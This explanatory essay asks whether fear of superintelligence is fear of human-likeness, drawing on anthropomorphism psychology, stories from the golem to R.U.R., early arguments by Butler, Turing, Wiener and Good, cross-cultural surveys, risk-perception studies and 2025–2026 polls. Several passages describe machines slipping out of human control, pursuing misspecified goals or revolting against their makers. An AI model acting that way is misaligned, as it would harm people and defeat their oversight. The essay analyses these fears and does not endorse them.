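# Is the Fear of Superintelligence a Fear of Something Too Human-Like?

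## What does it mean to ask whether the fear is about human-likeness?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea to 1965, when I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself and so leave human intelligence far behind. Many people fear this prospect, and they disagree about what sort of fear it is. Some attribute the fear to psychology and culture, saying that people picture a rival with human motives or resent a machine that does what only people used to do. Others hold that the danger is real and would be just as real if the machine did not resemble us at all.

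The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He left open whether it is conscious and what it is made of, which could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Companies and the scientific community do not count, because they are not intellects and do badly at many things that one brain does easily, such as holding a conversation in real time. The definition uses humans only as a standard of ability to exceed, so a system could meet it without a face, a voice, feelings or any motive that a person would recognise.

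Politicians have begun to use the word "superintelligence" more loosely. In September 2026, US members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar applied it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* to any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That lowers the bar from far beyond the best humans to level with humans, so two people who say they fear superintelligence may have different machines in mind.

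Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, motives or ways of thinking to something that is not human. It is something an observer does. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, keep it apart from anthropomorphic design, which is what engineers do when they give a system a name, a voice or the habit of writing "I". *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a framework for research on robots, draws the same line. It is a useful line, since people swear at printers, which nobody designed to resemble anyone. Nor is anthropomorphism a mistake by definition. Whether a particular attribution is wrong depends on the machine, and Freire and colleagues leave room for some attributions being right. The opposite habit is mechanomorphism: assuming that an AI must behave like a simple, blind machine because it is not human.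 (Freire and colleagues use that word a little differently, for seeing machine-like properties in things that are not machines, people included.)

### Why people see minds in machines

The standard psychological account of anthropomorphism is the three-factor theory of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, in *On seeing human* (2007). They wanted to explain why it varies so much, for example why someone pleads with their car on a cold morning but treats it as a machine for the rest of the week.

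One factor is that people know a great deal about being human and very little about being anything else, so the human case is the most readily available model. Small cues such as eyes or a voice may be enough to bring it to mind, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an account of the research from Epley's own university.

Another factor is what psychologists call effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict a thing well enough to deal with it. Treating something as if it had intentions is a quick way to predict what it will do. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues varied how unpredictable a nonhuman agent seemed in five studies and concluded that a stronger need to predict makes people anthropomorphise more. The remaining factor is the wish for company. The theory predicts that people who feel cut off from other humans will more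 readily see human-like minds in nonhuman things.

A chatbot engages all of these at once, because it talks, even its makers cannot fully predict it, and it is available at any hour. The talking probably matters a good deal. Until recently only people could produce long, apt and novel stretches of language, so such language was decent evidence of a mind. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind a chatbot's language, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, and they doubt that knowing one is dealing with a computer is enough to stop it. Even users of ELIZA, a much cruder program from the 1960s scripted to imitate a psychotherapist, read understanding and empathy into its replies.

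The habit may also have an evolutionary explanation. Freire and colleagues report the view of Justin Barrett, who studies the cognitive origins of religion, that humans detect agents too readily because mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator only wastes a moment, while the opposite mistake can be fatal.

Anthropomorphism is part of mind perception, the broader process by which people judge whether something has a mind. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) tested whether people make this judgement on a single scale from less mind to more. Visitors to a website compared pairs of characters from a set of thirteen, which included a baby, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one capacity or personal judgement, such as which character was more able to feel pain or which one the visitor would rather save from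 destruction.

Gray and colleagues identified two dimensions in the 2,399 completed surveys. Experience, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and rage. Agency, the capacity to act, included self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings and Agency for only 8%, but both were related to moral judgments. The more Agency respondents saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82), while their reluctance to harm a character rose with the Experience they saw in it (0.85). The typical respondent was about thirty, white, Christian and a Democrat, with some college education, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

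Respondents in that study gave God a great deal of Agency and little Experience, so people can evidently conceive of a mind that plans and acts without feeling much. Desire fell under Experience, with pain and rage, while planning fell under Agency. If people ordinarily sort minds this way, someone who is sure that a machine cannot feel may come to assume that it also cannot want anything, and someone who grants that it has aims may come to imagine it as proud or angry. Gray and colleagues did not test for either inference, but both are easy to find in arguments about AI.

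*On seeing human* explains when people look for a mind, and the two dimensions of mind describe what they look for. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) uses friends and enemies to connect the theories. People seek closeness with friends and try to anticipate enemies, and both motives lead them to attribute mental states. Someone who already regards a machine as a rival therefore has a reason to look for intentions in it before it has done anything.

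### Four ways to be too human-like

The complaint that a machine is "too human-like" can mean at least four things.

Human-likeness can mean that the machine looks or talks like a person. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) identifies 17 human-like behaviours in 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public archive and in replies to 100 of the researchers' own prompts. Some are as slight as saying "I apologize for the confusion" or "Glad you enjoyed it!" The models they prompted, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are old by now, but the examples show that this kind of likeness consists of surface features anyone can see.

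Human-likeness can mean that the machine feels as a person does. Such a machine would be sentient, able to have good or bad experiences such as pleasure and pain. A machine that suffered when its operators shut it down would be an example. A chatbot that writes "I completely understand" to an unhappy user is talking like a person, but that doesn't show whether it feels anything.

A machine could also be human-like in its motives. It might resent taking orders, crave standing among its peers and enjoy being in charge. Having a goal is not enough for this kind of likeness. A chess program aims at checkmate, but that is not a human longing. Autonomy, the capacity to set or change one's own goals and act without being told to, is not enough either, because a system might set itself goals that no human has ever had. When critics say that the arguments for danger rest on projection, they usually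 mean that the arguments assume machines would have human motives.

Finally, the machine might do what only people could do before. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, following Bostrom, recall that people considered mastery of chess a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it. A program that wins at chess has no face, feelings or ambitions, but it can still unsettle someone who thought chess was part of what makes humans special. Psychologists call this discomfort distinctiveness threat.

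The opposite worry is that a superintelligence would be too alien to care about us. A human enemy needs food, air and other people, and pity, shame or a good offer will sometimes move him. A machine with none of these needs or feelings might destroy people as a farmer ploughing a field destroys the nests of mice, without ill will. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the phrase "strange intelligence" for something milder. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few humans would make. Their phrase describes a system's abilities rather than its motives, and a system could have strange abilities without being indifferent to people, or the reverse.

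Plenty of people seem to fear machines both for being like us and for being unlike us. The work on effectance suggests how these apparently inconsistent fears can coexist. A strange machine is hard to predict, and unpredictability pushes people to attribute a human mind to it. So people may see the machine as strange first and as human-like afterwards.

### Cause, content and warrant

Even after we fix one sense of "human-like," the word "about" is still ambiguous. Someone who asks whether the fear is *about* human-likeness may be asking what causes the fear, what people are afraid of, or whether there is anything to fear.

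The cause of a fear is whatever brought it on and keeps it going. For the fear of superintelligence, the cause could be a film, an unnervingly chatty assistant, a news story or an argument in a book. It could also be something unrelated to human-likeness, such as the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable and catastrophic, which risk researchers call dread risk. Psychologists and historians can investigate the causes of a fear, and the frightened person may be wrong about what caused hers.

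The content of a fear is what the person is afraid of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emotion* (2018) distinguishes an emotion's particular object, which is a thing or state of affairs, from its formal object, which is the property that the person feeling the emotion implicitly ascribes to that thing. The formal object of fear is danger, so someone who is afraid of a bear takes the bear to be dangerous. The content of a fear of superintelligence is therefore some machine, real or imagined, together with some way in which it would do harm. Asking people exactly what they expect to happen is a fair way to identify that content.

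Warrant concerns whether the danger justifies the fear, and philosophers separate two standards for this. *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (Blatter, 2025) sets out the common view that fear is *fitting* if there is a non-trivial probability of harm to something valued, and *warranted* if the person has good reason to think there is. If someone has good reason to believe she has won the lottery but hasn't, her joy is warranted but not fitting. Blatter argues that the common view runs into trouble with fears about matters already settled, such as whether one left the stove on, and revises it, but the simple distinction is enough for most future harms. Nobody yet knows how a superintelligence would turn out, so people who argue over whether the fear is reasonable are mostly arguing over what the present evidence supports. Whether being afraid is *useful* is a separate question.

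There can be a real danger even when a fear has a bad cause. A child might refuse to go down to the cellar because of a ghost story. The story is the cause of the fear and a ghost is its content. The fear does not fit because there is no ghost, but the cellar stairs may still be rotten. Similarly, the human tendency to see predators too readily is no evidence about what is in Barrett's bush. Causes can bear on whether a belief is warranted, most obviously when the same cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Philosophers call an argument of that form a debunking argument. Whoever makes one has to find a psychological cause and also show that it would produce the fear whether or not the danger was real.

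### "I am afraid it will take over"

Suppose a woman says she fears superintelligence after an evening with a voice assistant that joked with her, sympathised and remembered her birthday. The human-like talk set off her fear, but if you ask her what she expects, she describes software that runs the banks and the power grid and that nobody can switch off. Human-likeness caused her fear but is no part of what she fears. Whether the fear is warranted depends on how likely people are to lose control of such software, not on how human-like the assistant seemed.

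Now suppose a man says the same words after reading a dry technical report on the risks of losing control, but he imagines a tyrant that hates its makers for keeping it in service. An argument caused his fear, and the human-likeness is only in its content, in the motives he supplies. If no machine will ever hate anyone, the fear he has does not fit the facts, even if every line of the report was correct. He is like the child with the ghost and the rotten stairs.

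A translator may also say she fears superintelligence, meaning that AI will take over her trade. She is worried about a machine doing work that only people could do before. She doesn't expect a coup or attribute motives to the machine, and she could have excellent evidence for her fear without believing that superintelligence will ever arrive.

Official statements of the fear tend not to mention resemblance to humans. A press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to "machines humans cannot control", and the summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". This wording specifies what is feared, but not why the fear caught on among voters or whether the danger is real. To plan and execute anything, a machine would need Agency in the sense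 of Gray and colleagues, but nothing in the wording requires it to have Experience.

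## Where does the fear of thinking machines come from, and do all cultures share it?

People imagined artificial servants long before anyone could build one. The Conversation lists the golden handmaids of the Greek god Hephaestus, the bronze giant Talos, the brass heads that medieval writers described as oracles, and the golem of Jewish legend. Most of these servants do their work. When people worry about AI, they bring up the stories in which the servant turns on its maker, for reasons that are quite different in each story.

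### The golem, the creature and the robot

The best-known golem belongs to Rabbi Judah Loew of sixteenth-century Prague. The rabbi shapes a man from clay, brings him to life by putting a holy name in his mouth, and sets him to fetch water and guard the Jewish quarter. The golem cannot speak and obeys every order. Each Friday the rabbi takes the name out so that the golem will rest on the Sabbath. One week he forgets, and the golem runs wild until the rabbi gets the name back. In a Polish version the golem keeps growing, and when his maker finally rubs out the letter that keeps him alive, the clay falls and crushes the maker. In these versions, neither golem wants anything or resents anyone, so the harm is hard to call a rebellion. It comes from a strong servant and a careless owner. In some later tellings, though, the Prague golem falls in love and turns violent when the woman refuses him.

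The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) wants companionship. He learns to speak by listening to a family through their cottage wall, reads Milton, and hopes the family will befriend him. Everyone who sees him recoils, starting with his maker, Victor Frankenstein, who runs away on the night the creature wakes. The creature kills Victor's young brother, then asks for a mate and promises to take her to South America and trouble nobody. Victor agrees but tears the unfinished female to pieces, partly because he imagines the pair breeding a race that would threaten humanity. The creature then kills Victor's bride and his friend. The plot depends on the creature's loneliness, but Victor fears that another species might replace people, and he brings on the last murders by acting on that fear.

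Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Its robots become dangerous by becoming more like humans. They are made of flesh rather than metal and look like people, and a company sells them as cheap workers. At first they feel neither pain nor fear. Then a scientist at the factory, urged by a woman who pities them, makes some of them more like humans, and those robots lead a revolt. One declares that he wants to be a master, not to have one. The robots kill every human but one, and a robot tells the survivor that to be like people they had to kill and rule, as history books show.

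By the 1940s, the American writer Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which an artificial being destroys its maker. He coined the phrase "Frankenstein complex" to criticize the ingrained expectation that this would happen. He thought people with the complex were treating an engineering problem as a punishment for forbidden knowledge. People put hilts on knives to protect their hands, and Asimov likewise gave his robots a safeguard, the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot must not harm people, must obey them unless doing so would cause harm, and must protect itself unless doing so would break either of the other laws.

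Asimov's plots are less reassuring than his essays. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium. Because the order is casual and the selenium pool is dangerous, the robot circles the pool at the distance where obedience and self-protection balance. It has no grudge against the men, but they are running out of time to survive. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, calls Asimov's laws of robotics "a storytelling device" and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them.

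### The argument outside fiction

Non-fiction writers were worrying about machines before Čapek was born. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life. He compared natural selection among animals to the way people kept and improved the machines that served them best. He argued that people were building their own successors as rulers of the earth. His machines have no ambition, jealousy or greed. They gain the upper hand because people spend more and more of their lives tending them. They treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, because they need human help to reproduce. Butler was a satirist, and he ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, adding that if this is impossible, people are already the machines' servants.

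Alan Turing, who had loved Butler's novel *Erewhon* since his youth, adopted its conclusion. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes his 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. In a BBC broadcast the same year, Turing also worried that even if people could keep such a machine under control by cutting the power at the right moments, they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species, much as they would if pigs or rats overtook them.

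Turing (1950) had already listed this feeling among the objections to the idea that machines can think. In what he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, people hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful. He traced it to the wish to believe that people are superior to the rest of creation, suspected that it was strongest among intellectuals, and offered consolation instead of a refutation. The feeling he described is very close to distinctiveness threat, so a machine could provoke it by resembling people only in ability.

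In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a danger that comes from machines being unlike us. He started from draughts programs that could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. When a machine learns, its programmer no longer follows all the steps behind its decisions. The machine also works much faster than he does, so it may have finished by the time he understands what it is doing. He therefore cannot count on correcting it partway through or adding an instruction he forgot at the start.

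In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner by making bottles he cannot sell. In another, a machine that learns war from war games gets a winning score while losing the country, because the rules of the game left out what its owners cared about. He also used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener advised people to make sure, before starting such a machine, that they had given it "the purpose which we really desire". He expected bad results wherever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" work together without full communication about the goal. If he was right, a somewhat more human-like machine might be safer, because it would have a better chance of guessing what its owner had left unsaid. Of the old monsters, the golem is the most like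 Wiener's machine, and he later put it in the title of a book, *God and Golem, Inc.*

I. J. Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion" also doesn't depend on the machine holding a grudge. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that the machine could improve on its own design because designing machines is an intellectual task. Good thought that building the first one would take a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and the machine might well have worked in some human-like ways, but his argument doesn't rely on that. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo notes that people who quote the line often drop the proviso. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening, where Good worries about not having such a machine and says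 that human survival depends on building one early.

Shelley's and Čapek's plots depend on creatures with human feelings, so anyone who takes their idea of AI from those two will picture something human-like. But the non-fictional argument is hard to read as a technical version of *Frankenstein*. Butler explicitly denied that his machines had human passions. Wiener borrowed from old stories, but he chose ones about magic that carries out people's words literally. Later writers have reworked Wiener's and Good's arguments, and those versions would need to be examined separately to see whether they reintroduced human motives.

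### Slaves, settlers and tomatoes

Robot revolt is also only one of the things that people fear in stories about AI. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, some fictional and some not, and found four hopes, each with a fear attached:

| Hope | Fear that goes with it |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
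| Machines that fulfil one's desires | People becoming redundant to each other |
| Power over other people | Machines turning against us |

On their account, control helps determine whether a hope turns into its corresponding fear. Only the last fear involves an uprising. Someone who loses her job or friends to a machine need not think that it wants anything.

Dihal suggested in a lecture that the hopes and fears come in pairs because people who hope for a perfect servant or companion have to project human-like qualities onto a machine, and those same qualities would give it the autonomy to refuse. This explanation fits *R.U.R.* very well but fits the golem badly, since he does damage without having such qualities.

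Čapek's choice of word can also be read politically, with the fear of robots as a slave-owner's fear. The owner knows what he has done to his slaves and can guess what he would do in their place. The Conversation describes the robots of *R.U.R.* as slaves deliberately set against masters, and sees the play's influence in *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. In a related reading, the fear is a coloniser's fear that somebody stronger will arrive and treat him as he treated others. H. G. Wells made that connection openly in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), asking readers who find the Martians cruel to remember what Europeans did to the Tasmanians.

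The colonial reading has less support when applied to machines. Butler wrote his letter about man's successor while farming sheep in a British settler colony, but it never mentions the Māori. Both readings work best where the machine has a grudge, which an automated bottle factory does not. Wiener compared machines to slaves without assuming a grudge. A slave-owner wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and Wiener thought that nobody could have complete intelligence and complete subservience together. He imagined a clever Greek slave who ends up directing the affairs of a duller Roman master. This can happen without the slave hating his master, as long as he is better at the work.

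People have also applied the name Frankenstein to technologies other than thinking machines. On the day of the Hiroshima bombing, the American broadcaster H. V. Kaltenborn told his listeners that for all anyone knew "we have created a Frankenstein", and that an improved bomb might one day fall on them. In 1992 Paul Lewis, a professor of English in Boston, coined the word "Frankenfood" in a letter to *The New York Times* about genetically modified crops, and opponents of the crops adopted it. The press also compared a computer to the bomb. According to Oxford University Press (2018), it found an early machine of Turing's design "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb" when the builders exhibited a pilot model.

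People have compared the atomic bomb and genetically modified tomatoes to Frankenstein's monster without believing that either had feelings. They meant that somebody had made something and could not take it back. They left out the half of Shelley's novel that concerns the creature's feelings, such as its loneliness and its wish for a mate. So if a newspaper calls AI a Frankenstein's monster, we can't infer that the journalist imagines a machine with emotions.

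### Is the fear Western?

Nearly all the works discussed so far are European or American, and many people think the fear is too. East Asians, especially the Japanese, supposedly like their robots. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) opens with a Japanese film that fits this view. In *Sayonara* (2015), which an American critic found dreary, an android reads poems to a sick young woman as she waits for death after a nuclear disaster.

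Ge and colleagues' explanation is that people in European American culture see a person as a free individual who acts on a passive environment, so a machine that acts on its own upsets that order. They argue that an active machine seems less intrusive to people who see themselves as bound up with their surroundings, and they quote Kohei Ogawa's remark that in Japan "we can always see a deity inside an object". If they are right, the usual idea of anthropomorphism may be a little narrow, because people can treat a thing as alive and active without likening it to a human. They cite one study in which Japanese and Korean participants took a less human-centred view of a humanoid robot's mind than Germans and Americans did.

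A film and a remark are weak evidence about a whole country, though, and Japanese fiction also has robot revolts. Osamu Tezuka created Astro Boy, the usual example of the friendly Japanese robot, but three years earlier, in *Metropolis* (1949), he had drawn an artificial being who leads robots against people.

The survey by Ge and colleagues compares Americans with Chinese people. Each participant read about one imaginary future AI, which might manage a home, help a team at work or protect wildlife, and described what it should ideally be like. The first two rows below show average ratings from 1 to 5, and the others show the share of people who chose the option over its opposite.

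| | European American (127) | African American (105) | Chinese (116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling the AI | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of feeling connected to it | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Want it to have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Want it to have feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Want it to deal with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The gaps in the lower rows are very large. Four in five Chinese respondents asked for a machine with feelings and a will of its own, which suggests that such a machine doesn't frighten people everywhere. But the gap is smallest on the question closest to the fear of losing control. Cultural group accounted for only 5% of the variation in how much people cared about controlling the AI, against 17% for connection, and the Chinese average was still well above the middle of the scale. The African American answers mostly fall in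 between, which also makes it hard to speak of one Western attitude.

The samples were small and came from online panels. The Chinese participants were also younger and more often male, although the cultural differences remained after adjusting for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. A larger problem is that Ge and colleagues asked about an ideal AI, and a person could want a wildlife-protection system to have autonomy and still fear a superintelligence.

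In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked about less agreeable futures. They recruited 52 people in Germany and 60 in China through their own social networks, and each person rated 15 statements from a pool of 71 about what AI might do in the next decade. On a scale from −100 to +100, the Chinese participants rated the value of these prospects at about +20 on average and the Germans at −12. The Germans also saw more risk (18 against 4) and less benefit (7 against 22). Yet the two groups did not differ significantly on a standard questionnaire about attitudes to AI in general.

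The Germans rated the destruction of humanity by AI as very unlikely (−54), so their answers do not suggest that they were worried about an uprising. They most disliked the idea of an AI that knows everyone's secrets. Every German who rated it gave it the lowest possible score, while the Chinese participants mildly welcomed it. The Germans were favourable to an AI developing its own consciousness (+33) and the Chinese were slightly against it (−6), the reverse of the stereotype. Only about a dozen people in each country rated any single statement, so these figures could easily shift in a larger sample.

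Other research that Brauner and colleagues review makes a simple contrast between East and West harder to defend. Sindermann and colleagues (2022) also compared Germans with Chinese and found more acceptance of AI in the Chinese sample, but no difference in fear. Kelley and colleagues (2021) surveyed over 10,000 people in eight countries. Worry was prominent in the United States, Canada and Australia, and excitement in India, Brazil and Nigeria, while South Koreans stood out for calling AI useful. Since Brazil and Nigeria are not in the East, the division looks at least as much like one between richer and poorer countries, and Brauner and colleagues allow that nationality may be a proxy for economic conditions. In Wang's (2025) still larger survey, age, gender and education explained the most about people's views of AI, with men, younger people and the better educated more positive.

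## How does fear of AI compare with fear of nuclear power, genetic engineering and other technologies?

Surveys that cover only AI cannot show whether it frightens people more than other technologies do, or for different reasons. Psychologists have compared fears of different technologies since the 1970s, partly to explain why how much people fear a technology is only loosely related to how many people it kills. Cars kill many more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. Reactors do not resemble people, so if people fear AI for the same reasons they fear reactors, human-likeness may have little to do with their fear of AI.

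### How to measure dread

The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to work out how much risk people will accept. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues instead asked people directly, an approach researchers call the psychometric paradigm. Their 76 participants, from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, keeping the original list and almost all of the wording.

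Some participants first ranked the 30 items by how likely each was to kill people. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others against it, so that something twice as risky got 20. Handguns scored highest, at 77, followed by nuclear power at 64. Smoking and firefighting each scored 56, motor vehicles 50 and X-rays 20. The other participants scored the benefits in the same way. Everyone then said whether each item's risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to become.

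The most influential part of the study came next. Participants rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- whether the people exposed know the risk
- whether science knows it
- whether personal skill can avert it
- whether it is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at gut level
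- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

These scales overlap considerably. Risks that the people exposed don't understand also tend to be less well understood by science (a correlation of 0.85) and newer. Gut-level dread correlates with deadliness (0.75) and with killing many people at once (0.68). Fischhoff and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions that would produce overlaps like these, and found two. One was dread risk, the degree to which a hazard seemed catastrophic, certain to be fatal and dreadful at gut level. The other was unknown risk, the degree to which it seemed new, involuntary, delayed and poorly understood, both by science and by the people exposed. Researchers can then plot every hazard by its scores on the two dimensions.

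The makeup of the two dimensions has changed slightly since then. Later researchers found that lack of control went with dread, and by 2013 involuntary exposure also contributed more to dread than it had in 1978. But the same two dimensions reappeared, and people's ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed in 35 years (a correlation of 0.83).

In the 1970s, people rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of the scales, and much of that reputation survived. In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated it the most dreaded of the 30 items (5.28 out of 7), the least controllable, the most involuntary and the most likely to kill when something went wrong. They thought only commercial flying was more likely to kill many people at once. X-rays also expose people to radiation but scored just 2.49 for dread, so radiation alone cannot explain the dread of nuclear power. Participants thought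 science understood nuclear power about as well as it understood the average item on the list, so people can evidently keep dreading a technology after it stops being mysterious.

The 1978 study did not include AI. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, included it in the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings of 1,004 sources of risk that also covers vaccination and nuclear energy. They used the same nine scales as the 1978 study and added a question about how risky or safe each source is. With so many hazards, the earlier pattern of dread and unknown risk held only partly. The dominant dimension resembled dread and correlated strongly (0.82) with how risky things seemed overall. The second was only marginally more important than the third, fourth or fifth, and it did not match unknown risk very well. How new or unknown a hazard seemed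 was tied at least as closely to the dominant dimension as to the second. A chart with dread on one axis and the unknown on the other may therefore be too simple to show how people perceive AI.

The kind of superintelligence people warn about would fall at the frightening end of nearly all nine scales. It would be new and poorly understood. It could kill everyone at once, no personal skill would protect anyone from it, and most people would have had no say in its creation. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also covers spelling checkers, which would fall at the reassuring end of most of the scales, so an average rating for the phrase is a poor guide to how people feel about superintelligence.

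None of the nine scales measures whether a hazard thinks, feels or resembles a person, so on this account a superintelligence could be extremely dreadful without being human-like. But because researchers choose the scales in advance, these nine could not show whether human-likeness adds to the fear. Hussain and colleagues recognise this weakness. The nine ratings predicted 81.8% of the variation in the hazards' average perceived risk, and adding a model built from the words people associate with each hazard raised the figure to 91%. The nine scales had clearly missed something, though not necessarily human-likeness.

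### What the scales leave out

Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, had already found that the scales also missed the belief that a technology tampers with nature. *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (Sjöberg, 2000) reports two studies, one on the perceived risk of nuclear waste and one on that of a disaster like Chernobyl. In both, this belief predicted perceived risk much better than the usual scales did, and the scales added little or nothing once he included it in the analysis. *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (Sjöberg, 2002) again lists tampering with nature among the elements missing from the standard account of attitudes to technology.

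The objection to tampering with nature would apply to genetically modified food, which people often call unnatural. It might also apply to AI, if people feel that humans shouldn't make a mind. This objection would differ from distinctiveness threat, since someone could hold it without feeling that a machine had outdone them.

Critics also argue that the psychometric model explains far less than its supporters think. According to *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, the model accounts for only about 20% of the variation in perceived risk, and its apparent success is a "statistical illusion" created by averaging.

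A made-up example shows how averaging can do this. Suppose a quarter of the variation in people's ratings comes from differences between the hazards and three quarters from personal quirks, and that dread fully explains the hazards' share. Dread then explains 25% of the variation in individual ratings. If we average the ratings of 100 people, the quirks mostly cancel out, because one person's horror of flying offsets another's indifference to it. Dread now explains about 97% of the variation in the averages, although it predicts individual ratings no better than before.

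Hussain and colleagues' 81.8% and the critics' 20% can both be right. Averages help explain why people in general see nuclear power as riskier than bicycles, but they are much less useful for explaining why one person fears AI and another doesn't. Anyone who says that dread risk explains the fear of AI should say whether they mean differences between technologies or differences between people.

Sjöberg goes further in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, arguing that novelty has little effect on perceived risk and that researchers have measured dread badly. The dread scale does look a little circular, since learning that people see great risk in the things they dread isn't very informative. He also argues that experts perceive risks much as the public does, except that they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller.

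Some people who work on AI are conspicuous exceptions to that last pattern. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next decade at more than 10%. We can't infer the whole profession's views from a few outspoken insiders, but unfamiliarity with the technology is unlikely to explain their warnings.

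Genetic engineering is a precedent for experts warning about their own field. In the 1970s, biologists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms, and held back some of their experiments. People at first praised them for being responsible, but then the debate became heated, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and the scientists who had started it came under attack. Some people distrust leaders of AI companies for a different reason, suspecting that they talk about extinction to sell a product.

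### Is AI specially dreaded?

In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16%, about level with volcanoes and tsunamis.

Within about a year, polls had much higher numbers. The table compares YouGov's poll with four later ones, reported in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

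| Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | The likeliest causes of extinction, up to three | 16% chose robots or AI |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | How concerned they were that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Anadolu Agency, on a Politico poll, September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
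| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

The 2025 poll let respondents choose only three causes, so the right-hand column does not show that fear of AI more than quadrupled in a year. Someone who thought AI quite likely to end humanity could still have chosen nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic instead. The party figures suggest that this happened. Fewer Democrats than Republicans chose AI (12% against 18%), but 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

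Being concerned about an outcome is also different from believing it will happen. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* pointed out that asking people how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will end the human race is ambiguous. Some will take into account how probable they think it is. Others may simply report how terrible it would be, and hardly anyone thinks human extinction would be minor. Quinnipiac's wording made agreement easier still, because people only had to be concerned that future systems "could potentially" threaten survival. Jain's 27% comes closest to a judgement about what will happen.

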